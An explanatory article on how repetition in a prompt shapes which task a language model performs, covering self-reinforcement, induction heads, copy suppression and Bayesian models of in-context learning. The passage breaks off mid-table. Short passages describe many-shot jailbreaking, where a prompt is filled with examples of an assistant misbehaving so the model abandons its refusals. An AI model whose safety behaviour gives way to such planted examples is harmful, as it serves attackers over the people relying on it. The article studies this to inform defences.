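# How repeated text in a prompt influences which task a language model performs

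## What does it mean for repeated text to select a task?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models and perform whatever task the text they are given seems to call for, such as translation, arithmetic or conversation. Users can state the task, show worked examples of it, or both. *Task selection* is the model's implicit choice of which task to perform when a prompt could call for several. Repetition affects this choice. If a prompt repeats the same words many times, or contains many instances of the same behaviour, the model may continue the pattern even when doing so conflicts with an explicit instruction or its safety training.

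### How a model turns a prompt into an answer

A language model takes in text and returns a probability for each word that could come next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) illustrate this in *Speech and Language Processing* with an imagined model that, given "So long and thanks for", assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all" and 0.33 to "the". To generate text, a program draws one word from this distribution, adds it to the phrase and runs the model again on the longer phrase. If the program draws "all", the model then assigns "the" a probability of 0.77. Real models generate text in the same way but use tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

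The context is all the text the model reads before it writes its next token, and the context window is the most it can read at once, which in current models is hundreds of thousands of tokens or more. The model's output is added to the context as it is written, so each new word helps determine the next, as the user's words do. When a conversation outgrows the window, ChatGPT cuts the history and gives priority to the newest and most relevant parts, according to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how the company wants its models to behave.

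The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which soon becomes tiny. Researchers therefore tend to report the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability, measured in nats. The NLL of "all" is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82 nats, and the NLL of "the" after it is −ln 0.77, or about 0.26 nats. The pair "all the" has a probability of 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34, and an NLL of 0.82 + 0.26 = 1.08 nats. A lower NLL means a more likely response, and a drop of one nat makes a response about 2.7 times as probable. The total grows with length, so comparisons often use the average per token.

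NLL can show changes that would be missed by counting how often a model writes a response. If a response's probability rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, it will still rarely appear in a small sample, but its NLL will have fallen by almost 7 nats. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) use NLL this way in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* to track how close a model is to giving a response that its safety training should prevent.

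### What training adds, and what the roles mean

Developers first pretrain a model on an enormous body of text, with prediction as the only goal. The pretraining loss is the model's average NLL per token on text outside the training set. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposes using it as a common measure for comparing companies' models. The loss captures only part of what users experience. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it does not depend on the later reinforcement learning that teaches a model, among other things, to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

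A model fresh from pretraining often continues the text of an instruction instead of following it. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce an example from early work with GPT in which the prompt "Translate to French: The small dog" produced the output "The small dog crossed the road." This is a reasonable continuation of the text, but it isn't a translation.

Developers remedy this with post-training. In instruction tuning, they train the model on tens or hundreds of thousands of instructions with suitable responses, including refusals of illegal or harmful requests. In preference alignment, they make the better of two responses to a prompt more probable and the worse one less probable. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers usually follows. These methods shift the model's probabilities without adding a separate component that finds the instruction and enforces it. As Jurafsky and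 Martin stress, a model that answers a question or follows an instruction is still predicting tokens.

Chat models also receive their text as a list of messages, each with a role. The *system* message holds standing instructions from whoever runs the service, the *user* message holds the request, and *assistant* messages hold the model's replies. Many models have another role for the output of tools such as search engines. Special tokens mark where each message begins and ends, but the model receives the whole list as one sequence. The model learns what these markers mean during post-training. In Ackerman and Panickssery's account, it sees system text that is authoritative and never harmful, user text that may contain anything from typos to dangerous requests, and assistant text that is usually its own well-behaved output.

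OpenAI ranks messages by role. System messages outrank messages from developers (the customers who build applications on the model), which outrank messages from users. When two instructions of equal rank conflict, the later one takes precedence. Assistant messages have no authority, so under this ranking a hundred earlier replies cannot overrule one line from the user. However, developers can fill a prompt with assistant messages that the model never wrote. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec, which contains the ranking, as a target for behaviour and acknowledges that no training process can cover every case.

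### One prompt, two tasks

In in-context learning, a model picks up a task from material in the prompt. Its weights (the numbers learned in training) don't change, so what it picks up is lost when the conversation ends. The material is usually a set of examples, or shots, each a worked input-output pair. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, contrast prompts that describe a task, such as a request to translate "cat" into German, with prompts that only illustrate it through pairs like "dog → Hund". Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, group instructions, role descriptions and examples together as earlier context that makes later text easier to predict. On this view, an instruction and a list of examples are both cues to the task, and they may conflict.

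Suppose they don't. A prompt opens with the instruction "Translate each sentence into French" and continues:

> The shop opens at nine. → The shop opens at nine.
>
> My sister plays the cello. → My sister plays the cello.
>
> *(eighteen more lines, each with a different English sentence and its exact copy)*
>
> The train is late. →

Two tasks fit this prompt, translating and copying. If the task is the one in the instruction, the next words are "Le train est en retard." If it is the one shown in all twenty lines, the next words are "The train is late." A model that translates must treat the twenty lines as mistakes or as rows that nobody filled in, while a model that copies must treat the instruction as a leftover or as a heading that no longer applies. A person given this prompt would probably ask what the sender wanted. The model can ask too, but a clarifying question is one more possible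 continuation, with its own probability alongside those of the translation and the copy.

The choice of task shows up in the first token of the answer and need not happen in a separate step. "Le" and "The" each have some share of the probability. Once the program has drawn one of them, that token joins the context and makes the rest of the same answer far more likely. The model must settle on a task in the sense that it writes only one answer, even though it can spread its probability over both.

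This kind of ambiguity can arise without a conflict. *Instruction Induction* (2022) gives a single example with the input "The coffee is too hot" and the output "The, too, hot". The rule could be to list the words that contain the letter T or to list the words of three letters, so the example alone does not identify a single task. Recent work such as *Beyond Prediction* (2026) treats examples as evidence about a hidden task and examines whether they identify it uniquely.

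It also matters whether the candidate tasks are familiar. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023) separates task recognition, in which the examples identify something the model can already do, from task learning, in which the model picks up a new mapping from the examples. The model can already translate and copy, so the French prompt requires only recognition. A test prompt in *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (2024) sets a familiar task against an unfamiliar one. It puts a bracketed question mark between two numbers, and the answer is always their sum plus one. Ordinary addition is the obvious guess and has the higher prior, meaning the probability that the model gives a task before it has read any examples. Only the examples favor the plus-one rule. Post-training can be thought of as raising the prior of whatever task the instruction states.

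### Four things called repetition

The word "repetition" covers several different properties of a prompt. The French prompt can be altered to show each of them alone.

| What recurs | What changes | In the French prompt |
|---|---|---|
| One string, verbatim | Nothing | The line about the shop appears twenty times |
| A surface form | The content, and what is done with it | Every line has an arrow, but the right-hand side is sometimes French, sometimes a copy, sometimes a summary |
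| One behaviour | The sentences | Twenty different sentences, each with its copy |
| A claim or an instruction | Sometimes the wording | "Translate into French" stands before every line |

Different examples can narrow down a rule, but exact copies of one example cannot. Twenty copies of the coffee example would still fit both rules, while a single new example with the word "table", which has a T but five letters, would show which rule applies. Copies do help predict what text comes next. A line that has already appeared twenty times in a document may well appear again, so taking the repetition into account can help a system trained to predict documents.

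Examples bring their surface form into the prompt whether or not anyone intended it, so a form they share can mislead the model. *Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice* (2025) illustrates this with product reviews. If the example of a positive review is about a phone, the product category can bias the model's outputs. Claims and instructions can also be repeated by accident. Wang (2026), in *When More Becomes Less*, points out that systems which look up documents for a model often paste in several passages containing the same name or answer. Repetition can also be deliberate, and *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025) examines repeating the entire prompt as a technique.

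Real prompts mix these kinds of repetition, and the French prompt shows how hard they are to separate. Its twenty lines repeat one behaviour in a constant format with changing content, but each line also contains its own sentence twice, word for word. If the model copies the sentence about the train, it may have inferred that copying is the task, or the copy may come from a simpler mechanism called an induction head. This is an attention component that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and promotes the token that followed it. Both explanations predict the same output. Replacing the copies with German translations would help to separate them, because hardly any string would then recur within a line, and a model that answered in German would have to be following the behaviour.

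### Length and position

Adding examples to a prompt also makes it longer and moves the instruction further from where the answer goes. Suppose a model translates correctly after two examples of copying but copies after twenty. The number of copying examples could be responsible, but so could the prompt's length, if the model makes poorer use of an instruction far back in its context. Replacing the twenty examples with twenty lines of irrelevant text would test for an effect of length.

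In a carefully controlled experiment, Wang places up to thirty copies of a noun in a prompt and measures the probability that the noun comes next. To check that exact repetition causes any change, Wang replaces the thirty copies with random filler of equal length, with words of related meaning, and with thirty copies of an unrelated word. Wang measures the probability both directly after the copies and inside a new sentence that follows them, because an effect at one point may not hold at the other.

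Position is a separate confound. In the French prompt, the last copied line is next to the new sentence while the instruction is at the top, so a model that gave more weight to recent text would also lean towards copying. *Quantifying LLM Biases Across Instruction Boundary in Mixed Question Forms* (2025) lists recency bias, in the form of a preference for the last option presented, among the known biases of language models. Some sensitivity to order is intended, because OpenAI's rule that a later instruction replaces an earlier one of equal rank depends on it. An experimenter can change only the order by moving the instruction below the twenty lines, which keeps the number of examples and the length the same.

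### A vulnerability, and can training reduce it?

Whether sensitivity to repetition is a vulnerability depends on who controls the context, what the pattern overrides, and how strong the effect is. Examples are useful because a model can take its task from them, and Ackerman and Panickssery describe in-context learning as a powerful ability that gives users more precise control. They also study its abuse in many-shot jailbreaking, in which someone fills the prompt with examples of an assistant misbehaving to get a model to drop its safety behaviour. Writing an English sentence where a French one should be is a nuisance, but the same tendency is more serious if an outsider can supply the repeated text and the behaviour it displaces is a refusal.

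Another question is how far training can reduce a model's sensitivity to repeated text. Post-training might make an unwanted response less likely at the outset, or it might reduce how much each further example raises the response's probability. If it only lowers the initial probability, a longer prompt can make up the difference, and context windows have become very long. Reducing the effect of each example would be a more lasting fix, but it could also make the model harder to teach by example, because the model would respond less to patterns in its prompt.

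## Why does text that has appeared before become more likely to appear again?

Early language models often got stuck in loops. Under greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, a model might repeat one sentence until it ran out of room. *Learning to Break the Loop* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a model continues an encyclopedia passage about a lunar crater. The model writes one sentence about the crater's age, then writes that the South Crater lies on the southern edge of the northern highlands, and repeats that second sentence from then on. People almost never write this way. In Wikitext-103, the collection of Wikipedia articles on which that model trained, the rate of back-to-back sentence repetition is 0.02%, so the model can't have learned to loop by imitating text that loops.

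### Each repetition makes the next more likely

Xu and colleagues looked for the cause by comparing a word's probability with and without an earlier copy of that word. For example, they compared the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges. I love". Their model had 750 million parameters, about as many as GPT-2 Large. They tested it on 3,000 sentences, repeating each one up to 100 times. A third of the sentences came from Wikipedia, a third came from books, and a third were made of random words.

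A single earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90% of the tokens, and further copies raised it almost without interruption until it levelled off. Xu and colleagues named this the self-reinforcement effect. Sentences that started out fairly probable rose in probability faster, and to a higher level, than random strings did. This helps explain the loops, because greedy decoding produces probable sentences, which reinforce themselves most. Once the model has repeated one of them, a second repetition becomes more likely than the first was. Sampling tokens at random from the distribution lowers the risk, because the sentences start out less probable and each draw is a chance to leave the loop.

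Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*, found the same effect in eleven models with 125 million to 65 billion parameters. In LLaMA-7B, repeating the sentence "Answer is A" raised the probability of "A" after "Answer is" from 0.03 to almost 1. Strings of random tokens, which start with a probability near zero, also ended up close to 1. Xu and colleagues had earlier seen much weaker reinforcement for such strings, and Yan and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the size of the newer models and their training data. I think the result for random strings is stronger evidence for a theory of copying, because plausibility or relevance can't explain it.

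### Two shared tokens are enough

Most prompts don't repeat whole sentences. A list of examples, for instance, usually keeps its format and changes its content, so Yan and colleagues tested what happens when only part of a sentence repeats. They repeated random sentences twenty times each, keeping a few tokens in place and replacing the rest with new random tokens each time. They illustrate this with the series "Apple there is red", "Apple logo is red", "Apple juice is red".

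When two tokens were kept across repetitions, the first made the second more likely. Within several repetitions, the probability of the second token rose from about 0 to 0.4 if the two were adjacent, and to about 0.2 if other tokens stood between them. The number of tokens in between made little difference. Keeping four tokens strengthened the effect, since each one helped predict all those after it. The effect was also stronger in larger models, especially when the kept tokens were not adjacent. Yan and colleagues call it token co-occurrence reinforcement.

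Because repeated text becomes more likely, the format of a prompt influences the answer. In one test, LLaMA-65B saw worked examples of multiple-choice exam questions, each ending in "Answer:" and a letter. Replacing the questions and the text of the options with random tokens hardly changed the model's tendency to respond with one of the four letters, but that tendency fell sharply when the option letters and the word "Answer:" were replaced with equivalents. The model was getting the form of its answer from the repeated tokens. The same associations can also make it favour a letter just because that letter is common in the examples.

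Associations can also conflict. If "A" preceded "D" in one line and "b" preceded "E" in another, a new line containing both "A" and "b" supports two different endings. Yan and colleagues propose viewing in-context learning as a combination of many such links, some strong and some weak. They acknowledge that their experiments covered only surface patterns, which is limited evidence for such a broad claim.

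### Why prediction training teaches copying

Documents mention the same people and terms repeatedly, and programs reuse the same variables. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) reports that about 60% of the tokens in FineWeb-Edu, a popular training corpus, have appeared earlier in the same stretch of 4,000 tokens. Yan and colleagues divided 5.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia into stretches of 1,024 and found that the more often a word had occurred in a stretch, the more likely it was to occur again. Some of that trend may come from words that are common everywhere, since these are the words that reach high counts.

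In a more direct experiment, they trained small models of 267 million parameters to predict the last quarter of a passage from the first three quarters. One model received the first three quarters intact, another received them with every token that recurs in the last quarter masked, and a third received them with an equal number of random tokens masked. The model without the recurring tokens finished with a higher loss than the other two, so those tokens carry information that the rest of the passage doesn't replace.

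This suggests why models get stuck in loops. Human writing often repeats words and phrases but hardly ever repeats a full sentence straight away. If a model learns a general habit of copying from those words and phrases, it will wrongly apply the habit to sentences too. The evidence doesn't quite establish this, because Yan and colleagues compared the three models' losses, not their tendency to loop.

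### How an induction head copies

A language model keeps a long list of numbers for each token position, and its layers update these numbers in turn. Within a layer, attention heads bring information from earlier positions to the current one. After the last layer, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next token and converts these scores into probabilities.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) describes how two attention heads in different layers can work together to copy earlier text, for example when the text so far is "The cat sat on the mat. The cat".

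1. A head in an earlier layer copies information about each token into the position after it. The position of "sat" now also holds the information that "cat" came before.
2. The current token is "cat". The induction head, in a later layer, matches it against that stored information and attends to the position of "sat".
3. The induction head raises the logit of "sat".

Once "sat" is in the text, the same steps promote "on", then "the", and so on to the end of the sentence. The rule doesn't depend on what the tokens are, so it also works on random strings. Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by whether they carry out steps 2 and 3 on a repeated random sequence. Each additional copy of a sentence adds another matching position, which is one plausible reason the probability rises with the number of copies.

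In the prompt that asks for French but shows twenty copied English sentences, induction heads favour copying from the first token. Every earlier arrow comes before an English word, so matching on the arrow makes English words more likely. After "The", several words could come next, because more than one line starts that way. After "train", there is only one match, and the rest of the sentence is easy to copy.

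The rule also causes errors. Olsson and colleagues used the opening of the first Harry Potter book to compare snapshots of a model from before and after its induction heads formed. The later snapshot was much better at completing the name "Dursley" when it reappeared, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier instances of "Mrs".

Yan and colleagues tested the first step of this mechanism in LLaMA-65B. When they stopped every token from attending to the one directly before it, the reinforcement between adjacent tokens became ten times weaker. This is causal evidence that fits the two-head account, but it isn't specific to induction heads, because the change also blocks everything else the model does by attending to the previous token.

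### How much depends on induction heads

Olsson and colleagues hypothesized that induction heads account for most in-context learning, not just the copying of strings. They measured in-context learning as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text, which reflects how much the additional context improves the model's predictions.

Part of Olsson and colleagues' evidence is that induction heads formed at the same time as the gain from context increased. Models with more than one layer developed induction heads abruptly, after training on roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. In the same window, the gain from context jumped from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4, where it stayed. One-layer models, which can't build the two-step circuit, showed neither change. This evidence is correlational, and Olsson and colleagues suggest another explanation. Models may learn at that point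 to combine layers in general, which would make induction heads and other useful mechanisms possible at once.

They also changed the models' design to give each head direct access to the preceding token. With this change, one-layer models acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it sooner. Removing induction heads from small trained models that had only attention layers eliminated nearly all their in-context learning, but they did not run this experiment on their largest models. They rate their evidence as strong and causal for the smallest models, but mainly correlational for the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large ones.

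A later study, *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (Sabry and Belz, 2025), gives a reason not to judge a model by how many induction heads it has. Sabry and Belz trained models of up to 1 billion parameters on ordinary text, and others on the same text mixed with short copying exercises, each a run of 20 random tokens repeated once. The exercises increased induction-head activity but did not reliably improve the models' use of examples. On 14 standard benchmarks, the 1-billion-parameter models scored about the same, 24.2% with ordinary text and 24.3% with the best mixture. On simple tasks such as capitalizing a word, the largest model trained on ordinary text alone did best.

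Sabry and Belz then removed the strongest 2% of induction heads in each layer. This did more damage than removing the same number of heads at random, and the relative loss was greatest in models trained only on ordinary text. Those models relied on fewer, more important heads, whereas models trained with the exercises had many redundant ones. In runs that also included exercises with the second half reversed, heads for backward copying barely developed.

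### A second route that copies meaning

An induction head that works token by token can copy "waxwing" but can't turn it into the German or Russian word for the bird, which has different tokens and perhaps a different number of them. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) identified other heads that copy whole words or concepts.

Researchers identified concept-level heads by inserting activity from one run of a model into another. In the first run, a word such as "waxwing", made up of the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing", had already appeared and was about to recur. In the second run, the earlier text was different, so there was nothing to copy. The researchers took one head's output from just before the word's first token and inserted it into the second run. If this raised the probability of "ax", the token after next, the head was probably carrying the entire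 word. Most heads that scored well on this test were not the ones that copied single random tokens. When "windowpane" was about to recur, the token-level heads attended to "window", the next token to copy, while the concept-level heads attended to "ane", at the end of the word.

Feucht and colleagues disabled each group of heads in turn by replacing the heads' outputs with their averages over unrelated text. Without the concept-level heads, Llama-2-7B became worse at translating words and at giving synonyms and antonyms, but it still copied strings. Without the token-level heads, it could no longer copy nonsense, but it still translated. It could still copy ordinary English words when either group was disabled, because both groups can copy them.

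With 32 token-level heads disabled, Llama-2-7B paraphrased full sentences it was asked to copy exactly. It dropped "not without pleasure" from one sentence and changed "comments to his lines" into "comments on his lines". Llama-3-8B, asked to copy a Python loop, instead began a one-line expression that builds the same list. Feucht and colleagues compare this with deep dyslexia, a condition in which a person may read "canary" aloud as "parrot". The pattern held in three of the four models they studied and was less clear in the fourth, Pythia-6.9B.

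An experiment by Feucht and colleagues gives causal evidence for two routes and complicates the idea that copying is separate from following a task. When they moved the concept-level output from a Spanish-to-Italian prompt about the word "child" into a Japanese-to-Chinese prompt, Llama-2-7B wrote "child" in Chinese. The transplanted output determined the meaning without changing the output language. Another group of heads, the function vector heads, changed the language while the meaning stayed the same. Translation therefore seems to involve copying a concept, with other heads determining what to do with it.

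### Heads that hold copying back

Models would repeat themselves more if nothing counteracted copying. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied an attention head in GPT-2 Small that does this. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love" because that word is already in the text. The head detects this prediction, attends to the earlier "love" and lowers the logit for "love", which makes "war" more likely.

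McDougall and colleagues measured how much of the head's activity on ordinary web text is suppression. They removed everything the head did except attending to tokens the model was already predicting and lowering their logits. What remained reproduced 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's output. Removing the head altogether increased the model's loss, so suppression improves prediction overall. They don't explain what determines how strongly suppression acts in a given context.

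Suppression also makes it harder to measure a copying head's importance by disabling it. If nothing predicts "love" once the copying head is disabled, the suppressing head has nothing to suppress. The output then changes less than expected, so the copying head looks less important than it was. In a task about choosing between two names, McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of this kind of compensation to suppressing heads.

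### Copying develops before its correction

Models seem to learn copying first. In the task with two names, a model reads an unfinished sentence in which Mary and John visit a store and John then hands someone a drink. The next word should be "Mary", but "John" has appeared twice. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, tracked performance on this task in Pythia models, whose developers released snapshots from throughout training. After 2,000 of 143,000 training steps, the model with 160 million parameters preferred "John". It was correct on only 31.7% of prompts, compared with 50% for guessing, although its general loss had been falling the whole time. Nine more training runs with different random starting conditions or data orders showed the same dip in accuracy.

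Dahiya and Blondin traced the preference to a set of heads that copied the name. When they replaced the name with another in the information these heads read at its first mention, the heads' contribution moved towards the substitute. The head that would later suppress the repeated name was almost inactive at this stage, with under 1% of its attention on the name's second mention, compared with 85% a thousand steps later. To test whether the missing suppression mattered, they copied that head's final parameters into the early model and changed nothing else. This closed 35% of the gap between the early and final models' preferences at 160 million parameters, and 68% and 41% in two larger models. It is not known why copying develops first, but suppression may only become useful once the model has started copying.

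A model can avoid a wrong copy without working out the right answer. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, designed a test in which copying and applying definitions give different answers. The prompt defines endings for made-up words: "or" means big, "um" means one and "nak" means many. It shows a word for "big one", which ends in "or-um", but never one for "big many". Asked for "big many wug", a model that applies the definitions writes "wug-or-nak", and a model that copies the nearest example writes "wug-or-um". The researchers measured the copied answer's share of the two answers' combined probability.

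Of 17 models, six gave the copied answer at least 70% of that probability, eight gave it 30% or less, and three fell in between. Size did not determine whether a model copied, as Pythia-12B did so and the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B applied the rule. OLMo-2-7B, which has public training snapshots, changed in stages. Yang and colleagues blocked attention to different parts of the prompt and found that the nearest example had the most influence early in training. The word "many" in the request became more influential than that example between 336 and 630 billion training tokens. The model didn't beat chance at choosing among four answers until about 1.5 trillion tokens, and it couldn't write the correct form unaided until about 3.6 trillion.

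They also tried to cause the change in a small model by penalizing attention from ten copying heads to the nearest example. That attention fell almost to zero, but the model still never produced the right form. Models did learn to write it after training on documents that defined endings and then used them. At least in this task, a model may copy because it has no better answer.

### From recalling a fact to copying a claim

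A model's prompt may also contain a different answer from the correct one stored in its parameters. In *To Copy or Not to Copy*, Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026) examined how easily a model can be switched between copying the prompt's answer and recalling the stored one. Their prompts contain false claims, such as that Elkhorn Ridge, which is in Antarctica, is in the Americas. They recorded a model's internal activity when the false answer appeared in a relevant sentence and when it appeared in an unrelated one, and took the average difference as a direction. Adding a multiple of this direction to the activity pushes the model towards recall, and subtracting a multiple pushes it towards copying.

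Farahani and colleagues needed only a multiple of 3 to induce copying, whether they applied it at the false answer, the subject of the question or the last token of the prompt, and the text stayed fluent. Restoring recall took a multiple of 30, worked only at the false answer and made the output less fluent. They conclude that copying is easier to induce than recall.

"Easier" refers here to the size of the push and its side effects, not to its success rate. On one set of questions, pushing Gemma2-2B towards copying succeeded for at most 34% of answers, compared with 66% for pushing it towards recall, though the two tests used different prompts and aren't strictly comparable. The models were also small, at 1 to 2 billion parameters, and their instructions told them to copy an answer from the context if there was one. Farahani and colleagues list this instruction among their limitations, and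 it may well have favoured copying before any intervention.

### A separate component for copying

In an ordinary model, copying shares its machinery with everything else. Godey and Artzi instead built models with a component that does nothing but copy. It assigns a weight to each earlier position in the context, and a token's copying probability is the total weight of the positions where that token stands. A gate, λ, determines how much this counts:

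P(token) = (1 − λ) × P_ordinary(token) + λ × P_copy(token)

If the ordinary part of the model gives "train" a probability of 0.1, the copying component gives it 0.6, and the mixing weight λ is 0.5, the combined probability is 0.35. The model learns to set λ through ordinary prediction training and computes a new value for each token. The copying component adds up the weights of all the positions where a token appears, so a token that has occurred often can receive more probability than one that has occurred once.

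Godey and Artzi tested models of 1.7 billion parameters, with and without the component, on a random sequence followed by a copy of it. The models with the component predicted the copy almost perfectly if they could attend to the full context in at least some layers. An ordinary model got worse as the sequence grew, and did worse than uniform guessing at a total length of 2,048 tokens. On a sequence of 128 tokens, the models with the component had only 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models, apparently because the component had taken over the function of these heads.

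The gain seems to come from how the models train. An ordinary model's output layer scores a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens, and Godey and Artzi found that it lost over 99% of the training signal passing back to the earlier layers. The copying component scores only positions in the context, so more of the signal gets through. When they blocked the signal on that path, most of the gain disappeared. Models that read text byte by byte, with a vocabulary of 257, gained nothing from the component.

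## How does a model choose between tasks as examples accumulate?

Copying strings cannot explain how a model picks up a task from lines that have few words in common. A popular account treats the choice of task as Bayesian inference, in which the model combines how probable each task was before the examples with how well that task explains them.

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

The calculation uses each task's prior and a likelihood, which is the probability of an example if that task were the right one. The task's posterior, which is its probability given the examples, is its prior multiplied by the likelihood of every example, then rescaled so that the posteriors of all tasks add up to one.

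With only two tasks, it is easier to work with odds. Each example multiplies the odds by the ratio of its two likelihoods, so after n similar examples:

posterior odds = prior odds × (likelihood ratio)ⁿ

Suppose an unwanted task has a prior probability of 0.1%, and each example is 1.5 times as probable under this task as under the intended one. After 10 examples, the unwanted task has a probability of only 5.5%, so a test that stopped there would give little hint of the later rise. The probability reaches 49.7% after 17 examples. At the 18th, the unwanted task becomes the more probable one, at 59.7%, and by the 25th it has a probability of 96%.

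If the prior is one in a million instead, the unwanted task starts out a thousand times less probable, but it becomes the more probable one at the 35th example, only 17 later than before. Each example multiplies the odds by 1.5, so 17 examples multiply them by almost 1,000. The lower prior delays the change without making it more gradual, since the probability takes about 11 examples to climb from 10% to 90% in both cases.

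Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. The unwanted task starts with log-odds of −6.9 nats, and each example adds ln 1.5, or about 0.41. The unwanted task becomes the more likely one when the total passes zero.

A ratio of 1.5 is weak evidence. A translator would hardly ever leave a sentence unchanged, so a reader who took the lines in the French prompt at face value would favour copying by a huge margin after the first one or two. The ratio is lower if the reader allows for mistakes and unfinished rows, or if the examples are only loosely typical of a task.

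### A formula for the next example

Researchers can measure the probability a model assigns to the next example, though they can't read its posterior over tasks from its output. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) derives a formula for the next example's probability from Bayes' rule. In the formula, ρₘ is the prior of task m, and Pₘ is the probability of each example under that task.

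1. After n examples, the task's weight is its prior times the likelihood of every example, or ρₘPₘⁿ.
2. Dividing this by the total weight of all the tasks gives the task's posterior.
3. The probability of the next example is the average of Pₘ over the tasks, weighted by their posteriors. This puts one more factor of Pₘ into each term of the numerator.

p(next example) = Σ ρₘPₘⁿ⁺¹ / Σ ρₘPₘⁿ

Real examples consist of many tokens, and some are more informative than others. Arora and colleagues therefore multiply n by a constant K, the efficiency of in-context learning. For one task against an alternative, the formula becomes:

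p(next example) = (ρ₊P₊^(Kn+1) + ρ₋P₋^(Kn+1)) / (ρ₊P₊^(Kn) + ρ₋P₋^(Kn))

Here ρ₊ and P₊ belong to the task that the examples come from, and ρ₋ and P₋ to the alternative. If P₊ is 0.6 and P₋ is 0.4, the likelihood ratio is 1.5, as in the worked example. With a prior of 0.001 and a K of 1, the probability of the next example starts at 0.40, reaches 0.52 after 18 examples and levels off at 0.60. The starting probability depends mostly on the prior, and the final probability depends on how well the model can predict examples once it has identified the task.

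Halving the efficiency K delays the change of lead from the 18th example to the 35th, just as cutting the prior to one in a million did. An experimenter who knows only when the behaviour changed therefore can't tell whether K or the prior was lower. Unlike a lower prior, a lower K also stretches the whole curve, so the climb from 10% to 90% takes about 22 examples instead of 11.

Arora and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that the prompt is a list of identical examples, a strong simplification that makes every update the same. Taken literally, the formula gives twenty copies of one example as much weight as twenty different examples. They point out that other formulas for average behaviour, such as power laws, make the same assumption.

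### How well the formula fits

Arora and colleagues first tested the formula on small models trained from scratch. The training text came in equal shares from five random symbol generators, each with its own statistics. Each test prompt joined short samples from one generator, and the researchers measured the probability the model gave to the correct last symbol in each sample. Only models with at least three layers learned from the examples.

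The researchers compared their formula with three others. The first is a power law, in which NLL falls as C·n^(−a) + K, where K is now the level at which the curve flattens. Researchers had earlier used this form for harmful examples. The other two, a bounded power law and a logistic curve, level off at both ends. The table shows each formula's typical error as a fraction of the average probability, averaged over model sizes. Where the researchers fitted only part of the curve, the error is for the rest.

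| Part of the curve used for fitting | Bayesian | Power | Bounded power | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0.028 | 0.027 | 0.027 | 0.027 |
| First 5% | 0.049 | 0.062 | 0.114 | 0.081 |
| First 10% | 0.044 | 0.042 | 0.057 | 0.061 |
| First 20% | 0.035 | 0.034 | 0.036 | 0.035 |
| First 50% | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.029 |

The Bayesian formula forecasts clearly better than the ordinary power law only when given very little of the curve. Given the first 10%, the power law is slightly more accurate. The Bayesian formula's early advantage also depends on keeping it simple. A version with a separate likelihood for every pair of tasks fitted the full curve slightly better than the simple version, but its error when forecasting from the first 5% was 0.182, almost four times the simple version's.

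A better argument for the Bayesian formula is that its terms have meanings researchers can check. The five generators had contributed equally to training, and the fitted priors were noisy but roughly equal. K was generally higher for longer examples, as one would expect if they carry more information.

Arora and colleagues then fitted the formulas to seven instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. The average errors were close, at 0.163 for the Bayesian formula, 0.168 for the power law, 0.164 for the bounded power law and 0.160 for the logistic curve, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. The error varied far more by type of task than by formula. For Llama 3.1 405B, the Bayesian formula's error was under 0.01 on two sets of yes-or-no personality questions and 0.35 on harmful requests. For Gemma 2B, the error on harmful requests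 was larger than the average probability.

Arora and colleagues call a Bayesian interpretation compatible with language models' behaviour, but they don't claim to have shown that the models are Bayesian learners, since formulas with no Bayesian basis fit equally well. The idea of a prior that examples can overcome is still useful, and they use it to argue that instruction tuning mostly lowers the prior probability of unwanted behaviour. But the fits alone can't show that a model stores a prior anywhere.

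### Later examples count for less

With a constant K, the hundredth example adds as much evidence as the first. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, start from Bayes' rule too, but let the evidence grow more slowly than the number of examples. For N examples that all show the same behaviour, their formula is:

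log-odds of the behaviour = b + γN^(1−α)

The constant b is the log of the prior odds, γ sets the strength of the evidence, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the evidence from each additional example shrinks. An ideal learner that treated the examples as independent would have an α of 0. Bigelow and colleagues base this discount on earlier experiments rather than on Bayes' rule. Those experiments found that the NLL of successive examples falls as a power law, and the sum of such a curve grows as N^(1−α).

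In the worked example, suppose the first example still favours the unwanted task by 1.5 to 1, but the total evidence grows with the square root of the number of examples (an α of 0.5). Four examples then provide as much evidence as two did before, and a hundred provide as much as ten did.

| How the evidence grows | Example at which the unwanted task leads, with a prior of 1 in 1,000 | With a prior of 1 in 1,000,000 |
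|---|---|---|
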